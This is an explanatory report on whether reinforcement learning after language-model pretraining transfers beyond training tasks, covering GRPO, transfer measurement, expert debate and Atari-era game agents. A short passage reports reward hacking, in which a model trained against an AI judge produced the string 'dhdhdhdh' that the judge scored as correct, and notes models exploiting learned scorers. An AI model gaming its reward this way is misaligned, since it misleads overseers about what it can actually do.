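# Does reinforcement learning on top of language-model pretraining generalise beyond its training tasks? The evidence, including the evidence from games

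## How is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and what would count as generalising?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers usually train one in two stages. In the first, next-token pretraining, the network learns to predict each piece of a very large body of text from the pieces before it. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, programming exercises or games, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that RL applied directly after pretraining raised a model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

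The value of a gain like that depends on how far it extends beyond the training tasks. A program can score only some of the things people want from a model. If training on scorable tasks also improves the model at tasks outside the training, which researchers call transfer, a developer can train on a limited set and expect improvement on other tasks too. If it doesn't, every new ability needs its own tasks and scorer. Games come up throughout this argument because their rules determine the score, researchers can alter those rules, and anyone can invent a game that no model has been trained on.

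### Predicting text

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. To take one published case, the documentation for OpenAI's *gpt oss* models gives a list of 201,088 tokens and a text-only dataset of trillions of tokens. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token on the list. The loss measures how little probability it put on the token that in fact came next:

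$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the text, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them), and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to each token. A token that got probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, one that got 0.01 adds 4.61, and one that got 1 adds nothing. Training adjusts $\theta$ in small steps to lower $L$.

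Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents roughly as its training text would suggest. Given a mathematics problem, it may write a correct solution, a wrong one, or a second problem. The pretraining loss does not depend on whether the text is true. The base model does a very wide range of things at least occasionally, and the second stage of training starts from these.

### Maximising a score

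*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training a base model further, sorts the methods by what the model learns from. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. In preference tuning, it learns to produce outputs that another trained model scores highly. In RL with verifiable rewards, the main subject here, the scores come from an ordinary program, such as a unit test or a check that two answers match. DeepSeek's reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to placing the reasoning between the required tags. The company did not use trained models to score reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit the flaws in such scorers during large-scale RL.

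In RL terms, the model is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. For a mathematics problem, a rollout is a single response. For a game, it is a whole episode, in which the model reads the board, writes some reasoning and a move, receives the new board, and continues until the game ends. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for training language models in small text environments, compares the two cases. The main difference is whether the reward is for one response or for the whole episode. The goal in both cases is to maximise the expected reward, the average score the model would get over endless attempts at the training tasks.

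There is an obstacle. In pretraining one can calculate directly how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss. A unit test or a game emulator allows no such calculation, since it only returns a number. Policy-gradient methods get round this by asking a different question, namely how to make a given attempt more or less probable, and then weighting the answer by the score:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,(R(x,y)-b(x))\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

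Here $J$ is the expected reward, $y$ is an attempt at task $x$, and $R$ is the reward for that attempt. The baseline $b(x)$ is usually an estimate of the model's average score on the task. The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $y$ more probable. The update therefore makes attempts more likely if they beat the baseline and less likely if they fall short. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise without changing the average direction of the update. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows why the method suits games so well. The terms that describe how the environment responds do not depend on the parameters, so they drop out of the gradient, and the model can learn from playing and receiving scores without anyone supplying a model of the rules.

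The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ also appears in the pretraining gradient. In reinforcement learning, though, the model generates the text it learns from, and each text has a weight that can be positive, negative or zero.

### GRPO step by step

An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the baseline, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question.

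A round of GRPO begins with a batch of questions. For each one the current model writes a group of attempts, with enough randomness that they differ. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16, on 32 questions at a time. The scorer gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, and the training program turns the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

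When an attempt is scored only at the end, all its tokens receive the same advantage, including those in a bad step of a solution that reached the right answer. The program then updates the model's parameters to raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower the probability of those with a negative one. Clipping and a penalty both limit the change. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction away from its value when the model generated the attempt, and the penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy. The updated model then generates new attempts and the cycle repeats, which in DeepSeek's run continued for 10,400 steps.

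Clipping restricts rare behaviour more than common behaviour. *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows that under the usual limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 effectively has no upper limit. The team raised the upper clipping limit to 0.28 and dropped the drift penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started.

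Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of 0.433. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The success gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The four advantages sum to zero, so the single success carries as much weight as the three failures together.

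With two right answers out of four, the standard deviation would be 0.5 and the advantages +1 and −1, so a success counts for more when it is rare. If $k$ of $G$ attempts are correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this number also sets the size of the overall update for that question. The update is therefore largest when the group is evenly split between right and wrong answers, and it shrinks as the attempts come to agree.

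The advantage also depends only on how an attempt's score compares with the others in its group. If four poor attempts at a game with partial scores earn 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first again gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, as if the first had won and the rest had lost. *CoRPO* (2025) treats this as a defect, because training makes an attempt that beats the group average more likely whether or not it is correct.

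### When every attempt fails

If all four attempts fail, every reward is 0, which equals the mean. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the question contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all four attempts succeed, but then the model has little left to learn from the question.

Such groups, in which all attempts succeed or all fail, are common. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. About 66% of groups of eight are unanimous when the model solves a problem 5% of the time, as are about 98% of groups of sixteen when it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would provide no training signal.

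Sampling more helps up to a point. *DAPO* kept drawing questions until each batch held only those with both successes and failures, which raised its model's score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50 points. But the number of attempts needed rises steeply as success gets rarer. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that getting at least one success and one failure on a question takes an expected $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ attempts, where $p$ is the probability of success on each attempt. That is 3 attempts when $p$ is one half, about 100 when $p$ is 1%, and infinitely many when $p$ is zero.

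So RL of this kind can only build on what the model sometimes does already. Whether it then adds abilities or just makes existing ones reliable is a separate dispute, argued using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) show in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* that adding easier tasks can bring a problem within the model's reach. They gave a model of 1.5 billion parameters a list of connections describing ten paths of ten nodes, all joined at a centre, and asked for the route from the centre to a named end point. The model never found the route, and plain RL left its success rate at zero. So did three methods meant to help when rewards are scarce, two that credit intermediate steps and one that encourages varied attempts. When they mixed in an equal share of smaller graphs, with five paths of five nodes, the model learned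 to solve the large graphs too, with no change to the algorithm. In a related run, a model trained only on the small graphs solved around 65% of the large ones.

Partial credit can help in a similar way. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) started from programming problems on which no attempt passed every test, and rewarded the share of tests passed until a few complete solutions appeared. Training could then switch to the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Encouraging more random exploration seems to help much less. In *POPE* (2026), it left about the same share of hard problems unsolved after eight attempts as plain RL did.

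Some of the easy tasks Prakash and Buvanesh tried did not help the model solve larger graphs. When the easy graphs had only two paths, the model often explored two branches and then committed to an answer, which is not enough when there are ten paths. When the paths were only two nodes long, it looked the answer up in the list of connections and showed no sign of backtracking on the larger graphs. In both cases it mastered the easy half of the training set but did not solve the large graphs. The reward is the same whether an attempt succeeds through a general procedure or through a shortcut that fits the training tasks, and the update strengthens whichever one the model used. A high training score therefore does not show which one the model has learned, so the model must also be tested on other tasks.

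### Four distances of transfer

Studies vary enormously in how much their test tasks differ from the training tasks. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) observes that most work on RL for language-model agents tests them mainly on tasks much like the training tasks. This report compares studies on a scale based on what changes between training and test.

1. *A held-out instance.* The game is the same and the level is new. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, trained one model of 4 billion parameters on 100 text-based games and tested it on freshly generated instances of the same games. Its average return, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.012 to 0.319.
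2. *Changed rules.* The game keeps its shape, but something the model could have memorised no longer holds. In GeneralPoints, a card game from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Two kings, a four and an ace make 24 under the training rule, as (10 + 10 + 4) × 1. Under the test rule the same expression gives 30.
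3. *A new task of the same kind.* The game is different but draws on similar skills through a similar interface. Wang and colleagues trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and tested them on FrozenLake, where the player crosses a slippery grid without falling into holes. Both appear to the model as small grids of text, and both call for planned moves.
4. *A new domain.* The test is no longer the sort of thing the model trained on at all. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also gave their game-trained model problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection that includes algebra and geometry and asks for a direct answer instead of a sequence of moves.

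The borders between these distances are matters of judgement. Reasoning Gym, for instance, includes a category of games, so not all of it lies at the fourth distance from a game-trained model. The scale also does not measure difficulty. In one of the *RAGEN* runs, a small model trained on Sokoban solved 33.6% of ordinary puzzles, 31.6% of puzzles drawn with unfamiliar symbols, and only 6.6% of puzzles on a larger board. The new symbols belong at the second distance, because they change what a mark on the board means, but they lowered the score far less than the larger board, which is at the first.

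Measuring transfer also requires the model's score on the new task before training, to subtract from its score afterwards. The same Sokoban-trained model scored 18.4% on FrozenLake, but that doesn't by itself show that training on Sokoban helped, since GPT-4o, a much larger general model, scored 26.6% without fine-tuning on either game. It is better still to compare the trained model with one that got the same amount of training on something else.

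### What can pass for transfer, or hide it

Contamination is the presence of test material, or of guides to it, in the training data. The four distances are measured from the tasks used in RL, but the base model has already been trained on a large part of what people have written, which may include the test questions or a walkthrough of the game. RL may then only bring out something the model had memorised, and the result looks like a skill carried over from other tasks. Contamination can also hide transfer, because a model that scores high from the start has little room to improve. It is hard to measure without access to the training data. Wang and colleagues found that larger models did much better in a shopping task and a word-association task but only slightly better in Sokoban and FrozenLake. They attribute the contrast to how little the grid games overlap with pretraining text, which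 is a reasonable guess but isn't based on a measurement of the overlap.

Learning the answer format is a simpler and probably more common reason for a higher score. A scoring program has to find the answer before it can check it, so a base model that solves a problem but leaves the result in the middle of a sentence may score zero. A little RL teaches it to put the result where the program can find it. Its score then rises on every test with the same convention, in any subject, with no gain in reasoning. Format is often an explicit part of the training signal, as in DeepSeek's reward for tags or the small penalty in *RAGEN* for badly structured responses. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trains on mathematics problems using format and length as the signal instead of correct answers. A model trained heavily in one format can also fail a test that expects another. A fair baseline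 shows the base model the required format before testing it.

The harness is the software around a model that gives it observations, memory, tools and ways to act. A language model cannot play a game without one, because something has to turn the screen or board into input, decide how much of the past to keep, and turn the model's output into a legal move. Creus Castanyer and colleagues write the policy as $\pi_{\theta,\eta}$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\eta$ is the harness. (They count the format of the observations separately, while the definition here includes it.) RL changes $\theta$, but a better $\eta$ can also raise the score. In the survival game Craftax, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned on average 0.3% of the maximum reward when it read the game's own text descriptions, and 11.4% when it saw the same information laid out as a grid of characters. Each average covers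 only five episodes, but the model's parameters were the same in both cases. A poor harness can also hide a skill the model has, so a comparison of a model before and after RL has to use the same harness for both versions.

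## Why do researchers disagree about whether this recipe generalises?

Most people in this dispute accept that reinforcement learning raises a model's score on the tasks it trains on. They disagree about what makes a skill transfer to other tasks, and especially about whether predicting text is a sound foundation for that transfer. Most of the arguments come from essays and interviews, and several are not yet precise enough for an experiment to refute.

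### Prior knowledge and reasoning

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *The Second Half* (2025) that RL "finally generalizes". Yao describes an RL system as having an algorithm, an environment, and priors, meaning whatever the agent knows before training on the task. For decades researchers worked mainly on the algorithm and gave the agent almost no priors. OpenAI then focused on environments. It built Gym, a standard set of games for RL, and tried in its World of Bits and Universe projects to turn the internet into a game for agents. Its agents learned to play the video game Dota and control a robotic hand, but they never came close to using a computer as people do, and an agent that worked in one domain did not transfer to another. Yao thinks they lacked the priors that language pretraining later supplied.

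Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on Universe, similarly told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025) that the early work on games was "a misstep". The Universe agent was supposed to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but it began with no useful representation of what was on the screen. Clicking at random almost never earned a reward, so the agent had little to learn from. GRPO stalls for the same reason when every attempt in a group fails.

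But pretraining wasn't enough by itself, as Yao's own work shows. In 2019 Yao began fine-tuning GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to play text-based games. The resulting agent, CALM, needed millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not transfer to new ones. People play a new game much better from the start. Yao's explanation is that they can think as well as issue the game's commands. Before opening a chest, for example, they can think that the dungeon is dangerous, that they need a weapon, and that a locked chest might contain one.

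In classical RL theory, letting an agent think like this should make it perform worse. Yao gives the example of two boxes, one empty and one holding $1 million. Choosing at random earns $500,000 on average. Adding $n$ more empty boxes lowers the average to $1,000,000/(n+2)$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. Possible thoughts are like the empty boxes because they are unlimited and none directly brings a reward. Yao suggests that pretraining has already exposed the model to thoughts of this kind in many kinds of situations, so it can pick ones that prepare it to choose well, even in a new game. He offers this as an intuition and apologises for not fully making sense of it.

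The history fits Yao's argument but can't establish it. Between CALM and the reasoning models of 2025, developers added reasoning but also enlarged the models, the pretraining data and the RL runs, and any of these changes might explain the improvement. A cleaner test would give two copies of one base model the same RL on the same games, let only one copy reason before each move, and then try both on new games. If Yao is right, the copy that reasons should improve more on the new games, and its advantage should be smaller if the base model had little pretraining.

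"Generalises" is also ambiguous here. It can mean that one method works on many tasks, or that a model trained on some tasks gets better at others. Much of Yao's essay concerns the first sense, as do his later remarks. In June 2026, as chief AI scientist at the Chinese technology company Tencent, Yao contrasted AlphaGo, whose method suited only board games, with pretraining and post-training, which he considers a general method. Li (2026) published the conversation in *对谈实录*, and *姚顺雨首次亮相腾讯大会* (Huang, 2026) reports that Yao compared the method to a universal hammer. Such a method would still be useful if every task needed its own training run.

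Yao also makes the stronger claim. At the same event he argued that a good coding model needs far more than coding data, including conversation and reasoning, because generalisation is what matters most in large models. This could be evidence for or against transfer. If conversation data improves coding, something transfers, but if a coding agent needs separate training in search, conversation and following instructions, then training on code did not supply those abilities.

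### Is text prediction a foundation at all?

Richard Sutton, who invented several of the main techniques of RL and won the 2024 Turing Award, rejects the idea that pretraining supplies a prior. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), he told Patel that a prior is an initial belief about what is true, so there has to be a truth to compare it with. He argues that RL has one, because the right action is the one that brings reward, but that a model that predicts text has no goal and therefore no right thing to say. In his view, such a model learns what a person would say in a situation rather than what will happen if one acts.

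Patel objected that RL on top of pretraining provides the missing goal, and pointed out that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because the consequences of a mathematical step can be computed, whereas those of an action in the physical world have to be learned by acting.

That reply weakens the objection considerably. With a reward, one can check whether a base model's tendencies are any good, and GRPO does so with every group of attempts. The tendencies then serve as a prior in the ordinary sense, whatever their origin. What remains of the objection is the claim that the recipe should transfer among tasks where the model can work out the consequences of its actions, and do much worse where the model has to discover how the environment behaves.

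Sutton's argument about transfer seems stronger. "We're not seeing transfer anywhere," he told Patel, and he doesn't think gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, can be relied on to produce it. Several solutions may fit the training problems, and Sutton sees nothing in the algorithm that favours the ones that would also work on new problems. The small graphs in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments are an example, since a shortcut solved the easy ones and RL reinforced it.

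Patel countered that coding models increasingly choose good designs when many designs would satisfy the specification. Sutton replied that when models generalise well, researchers have adjusted them until they did. He also doesn't count a success as generalisation if only one solution was possible. Together, these two replies could be used to dismiss almost any positive result. To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to fix their method in advance and choose training tasks that several procedures can solve, where only one of those procedures also works on the test tasks.

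*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning predominantly from experience. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind and has since left to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), a commentary on the proposal. Silver and Sutton grant that language models have achieved "a sweeping level of generality", but they object that the models learn mostly from human data.

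By 2026 Sutton's objection had shifted somewhat. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning should work together. Javed, who founded Oak Lab with Sutton, accepts any amount of pretraining. Both object to freezing the model's parameters once people start using it. They reason from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent can only have a rough approximation of it and has to keep adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in.

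Continuing to train an ordinary network on one example at a time tends to erase what it learned earlier. To prevent this, Oak Lab proposes giving each parameter its own learned step size, so that most parameters barely change with each new example, and continually adding new random units so that the network doesn't run out of variety. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods. He acknowledges that a model with fixed parameters can still adapt through its context, the text it is currently processing. The experiment to run is therefore to place both kinds of agent in an unfamiliar environment for a long time. If Sutton and Javed are right, an agent that keeps updating its parameters should overtake one with fixed parameters, even when the fixed one has a full record of its experience.

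Karpathy's reply to Sutton starts from animals, which Sutton treats as the model for learning from experience. A zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned this by trial and error, so the ability comes from evolution. Developers can't rerun evolution, so Karpathy regards pretraining as a crude but practical substitute. Patel suggested that evolution supplies a way of learning rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining both gives the model knowledge and builds general procedures for solving problems, which he calls the "cognitive core". He suspects that the knowledge is holding the models back, because they rely on it when a situation is unlike anything on the internet.

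Han and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, tested whether language models can carry algorithms into unfamiliar programming languages. They report that the models fail, and they want developers to use RL from the start of training. The test is clever because a method for sorting a list is the same in any language, so a model that had learned it separately from its usual notation should be able to rewrite it in a new language once it knows that language's rules.

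The failure could also mean that the model never mastered the new language, so one would first check that it can write and follow simple programs in it. Even a clear failure of text-first training wouldn't show that reward-first training would succeed. Testing that would require training two models with the same computing budget, one with rewards from the beginning and the other with rewards only after pretraining, and comparing how well each applies a known algorithm in the new language. Researchers have begun to use RL earlier, as the full title of *RLP* (2025), *Reinforcement as a Pretraining Objective*, indicates, but using rewards during pretraining is a smaller change than replacing text prediction with them.

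### How much can one reward teach?

Karpathy accepts that pretraining should come first, but he has doubts about the RL that follows, which gives every token of a successful attempt the same credit, including the wrong turns. He describes this as "sucking supervision through a straw", because even a long attempt yields only a single number at the end.

A right-or-wrong reward conveys little information. When 3% of attempts succeed, learning whether a given attempt was right conveys about 0.19 bits, so a hundred attempts convey about 19 bits, however long they are. In pretraining, one token from a vocabulary as large as OpenAI's can in principle convey 17.6 bits, although most tokens convey far less because text is predictable.

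It is less clear that this noise limits transfer. A wrong turn that occurs equally often in successful and failed attempts becomes no more likely on average, because the failures push its probability back down. With enough attempts most of the noise cancels, so Karpathy's point is mainly about how many attempts training needs. But more attempts only strengthen a habit that goes along with success on the training tasks without being useful elsewhere. Sutton's worry about which solution training selects applies to habits of this kind.

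The obvious remedy is to score each step instead of just the result. No program can do that for most tasks, so laboratories use another language model as a judge. Karpathy recalls a case in which the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions began sensibly but then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that was not in the judge's training data and that the judge happened to rate as certainly correct. Laboratories can train the judge to reject such strings, but Karpathy expects there will always be others that it rates highly.

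RL is therefore most dependable where a program can check the result. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy said in a later interview that such tasks improve fastest. As developers add more RL, the gap between these tasks and others should widen if little transfers, but the others should improve too if skills carry over freely.

Karpathy also expects models to struggle with unfamiliar material, even when the result is easy to check. While writing nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines for building a chatbot, he used his own code in place of a standard component that coordinates several processors. Coding models kept trying to put the standard component back. This was one programmer's experience with the models of autumn 2025, and coding models have changed a great deal since. His claim can still be tested by training models on tasks with equally reliable rewards and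 comparing the gains on common and rare material of similar difficulty.

### Worse than people, or better than before?

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now head of Safe Superintelligence, complains more broadly in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Saanya Ojha, in *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era* (2025), relates his comparison between a student who has memorised every trick for winning programming contests and one who has a feel for the subject and copes better with open-ended work. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the contest student. On this view, a high score on practised problems is weak evidence of ability in the rest of programming, and more practice will do little to change that. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his prediction that scaling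 models up another hundredfold would make a difference but would not transform what they can do.

Sutskever and Yao could both be right, because Yao compares language models with earlier game agents, which hardly transferred, while Sutskever compares them with people. A model might transfer far more than CALM did and still far less than a person does. Patel's view is close to Sutskever's. He writes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that laboratories are building in skills, such as using Excel, one at a time.

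A fair comparison with people is hard because an adult brings decades of experience to a new task, while a model has been trained on more text than anyone could read. One reasonable approach is to choose people and a model with equal scores on contest problems, then test both on a related kind of programming that neither has practised. Sutskever's view implies that the people will do better, and that a larger model with more RL will close little of the gap.

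### What each position predicts

Han and colleagues ran a version of their own test. The other experiments are inferences from what each person argued, and those people might well want to change them.

| Position | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Yao: pretraining and reasoning together make RL generalise | After the same RL, a model that reasons before acting gains more on new games than one that doesn't | Both gain equally, or neither gains |
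| Sutton and Silver: agents must learn from their own experience | Over a long stay in an unfamiliar environment, an agent that keeps updating its parameters overtakes a fixed one | The fixed model keeps pace using only its context |
| Han and colleagues: RL should start with pretraining | At equal computing cost, a model rewarded from the start is better at carrying known algorithms into a new language | RL after text pretraining does as well |
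| Karpathy: the reward teaches little, and models lean on what they have memorised | With equally reliable rewards, gains are smaller on material that is rare on the internet | Gains are as large on rare material as on common material |
| Sutskever: models generalise much worse than people | People do better than a model with the same contest score on related work that neither has practised | The model does as well as the people |

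## What did Atari and other game agents trained from scratch show about transfer?

Most of the well-known game agents of the 2010s started with random parameters and learned only by playing. They are the natural baseline for RL on pretrained language models, because they show roughly how far RL training transfers to new tasks without text pretraining.

### One network for each game

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console, from only the screen pixels and the score. A 2015 version covered 49 games and beat the human benchmark on 29, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

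DQN works differently from the policy-gradient methods described earlier. For each possible action $a$ on a screen $s$, the network estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. When playing, it usually takes the action with the highest value and occasionally a random one. Training reduces the following loss, as Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) write it in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*:

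$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the move, $s'$ is the next screen, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the network's parameters, kept fixed for a while so that the target doesn't shift with every update. Suppose the network values a move at 2, the move earns 1 point, and the best move on the next screen is valued at 1.5. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so training raises the estimate from 2 towards 2.485. Repeating this over many moves spreads the credit for a point back to the earlier moves that led to it.

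The network was small, with about 1.5 million parameters, and took the last four frames as input so that it could detect motion. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports that training used 200 million frames per game and took about a week on one graphics processor. At 60 frames a second, that many frames would be 38 days of non-stop play.

DQN used the same network design and training settings for all 49 Atari games, but a separate copy of the network was trained from scratch for each game. Accounts of DQN often miss this and say that a "single network" learned them all. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well. Each score is therefore a separate result about learning one game. DQN was general in the sense that one method worked on many tasks, which is the first of the two senses that Yao's essay conflates.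 AlphaZero was general in the same sense, and it learned chess, shogi and Go with separate parameters.

A high score doesn't even show general skill at the one game, because researchers tested the agent on the game it had trained on, with the same levels in the same order. John Carmack, the programmer behind Doom and Quake, points out in his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025) that when a game always responds identically, an agent can learn from its own history of actions without looking at the screen. It then learns a sequence of joystick movements that becomes useless with the slightest randomness. To prevent this, researchers began to repeat some of the agent's actions at random. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues considered that fix superficial in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), because the agent keeps seeing nearly identical screens.

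### Small changes to a familiar game

Changing a game slightly can show what an agent has learned. *Schema Networks* (Ken Kansky, Tom Silver and colleagues, 2017) did this with Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The researchers trained A3C, a successor to DQN, on the standard game and then tested it on altered layouts with no further training. A3C averaged 0.6 points per episode when they moved the paddle up by a few pixels, and 9.6 when they put a wall in the middle of the screen. Their own system, which learned rules of cause and effect and used them to plan, averaged 41.4 and 35.2 on the same two tests.

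That system received a list of the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. A3C did little better when it received the object information too, scoring 11.1 with the raised paddle and 8.0 with the wall, so the input doesn't seem to explain the difference. A more serious problem with the comparison is that Kansky and colleagues didn't record A3C's score on standard Breakout, so we don't know how far it fell. They also trained it on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of DQN's usual amount, and its scores varied enormously between episodes.

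Another of their experiments is more informative, because they trained both systems until neither was improving. During training, hitting a brick earned a point if it was one of six colours and lost a point if it was one of two others, and the colours were scattered at random. In the test, all the good bricks were on one half of the screen and all the bad ones were on the other. An agent that had learned which colours earned points would have aimed for the good half, but A3C showed no preference for either side.

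Farebrother and colleagues tested transfer using the alternative modes included on many Atari cartridges. Designers had added these modes decades earlier to entertain players, so the changes couldn't have been chosen to make a particular algorithm fail. The researchers trained DQN on a game's default mode for 50 million frames, then tested it on other modes. They also trained new DQN agents from scratch on each of those modes to see what DQN could achieve there, a comparison missing from the Breakout tests.

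In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. DQN trained in the default mode scored 31.4 there, but 15.8 in a mode where the only difference was that some cars sped up and slowed down. A copy trained in that second mode scored 29.9. In Space Invaders, DQN trained in the default mode scored 259 when the player's shields moved from side to side, while a copy trained with moving shields scored 754. These changes are at the second of the four distances, and they would hardly matter to a person, because the same broad strategy still works in both games.

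The researchers also tested the Freeway agent every 500,000 frames during training. In the mode with changing car speeds, its score levelled off. In the other two modes, its score rose at first and then lost some of that gain, while its score in the default mode kept improving.

The network had learned something useful for new modes, although the direct tests hardly showed it. Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN on the default modes again, this time with regularisation, which makes it harder for a network to memorise, and then trained it for 50 million frames in a new mode. In a Freeway mode with more and faster vehicles, this agent scored 25.4, against 4.8 for one trained there from scratch for the same time and 7.5 for one trained there for twice as long. Farebrother and colleagues attribute gains in this mode to how rare rewards are. A new agent seldom finds any, while an agent from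 the default mode already tends to go up the screen and so reaches the other side often enough to learn. Earlier practice makes the first successes possible, as easier graphs did for Prakash and Buvanesh's language model.

### How many levels does it take?

These agents had practised on very few situations, so perhaps they memorised because memorising was enough. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with CoinRun, a simple platform game they built. The player runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin, and a program generates as many levels as needed. They used PPO to train each agent for 256 million steps, on training sets ranging from 100 levels to an unlimited number, and then tested the agents on levels they had never seen. They compared two networks, one with DQN's design and a deeper one called IMPALA.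 The scores are the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | DQN design, training levels | DQN design, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. After training on 16,000, they did almost as well on new levels as on the training levels. For the smaller network, the gap narrowed partly because its training score fell, presumably because it could no longer memorise so many levels. The deeper network had no advantage on new levels after training on 100, but a large one after training on 4,000, so extra capacity helped only when the training was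 varied enough.

Sutton complains that nothing in gradient descent favours solutions that also work on new problems. CoinRun partly supports this, since agents trained on 100 levels could have learned the general skill but mostly didn't. But agents trained with the same algorithm on 16,000 levels did learn it. Varied training can make the general solution score best, and ordinary training then finds it.

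The number of training levels needed to close the gap between performance on training levels and new ones depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, where the agent saw only the area around it and had to remember the rest, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones. The gap closed at around 128,000 training mazes. Cobbe and colleagues also tried common methods for reducing memorisation, such as masking random parts of the screen. Most helped, especially taking random actions during training, but combining several of the other methods was only slightly better than using one.

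The same team then built Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels of a game before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Their most telling experiment imitated the Atari set-up. The agent always began on the same first level and moved to the next one in a fixed order whenever it succeeded. In most of the games it became competent at the first several levels. But when the team shuffled the order and added other levels, they found it had learned "almost nothing" about the game in general. The experiment shows that memorisation can produce scores like DQN's on Atari, though it doesn't prove that DQN's scores came from memorisation.

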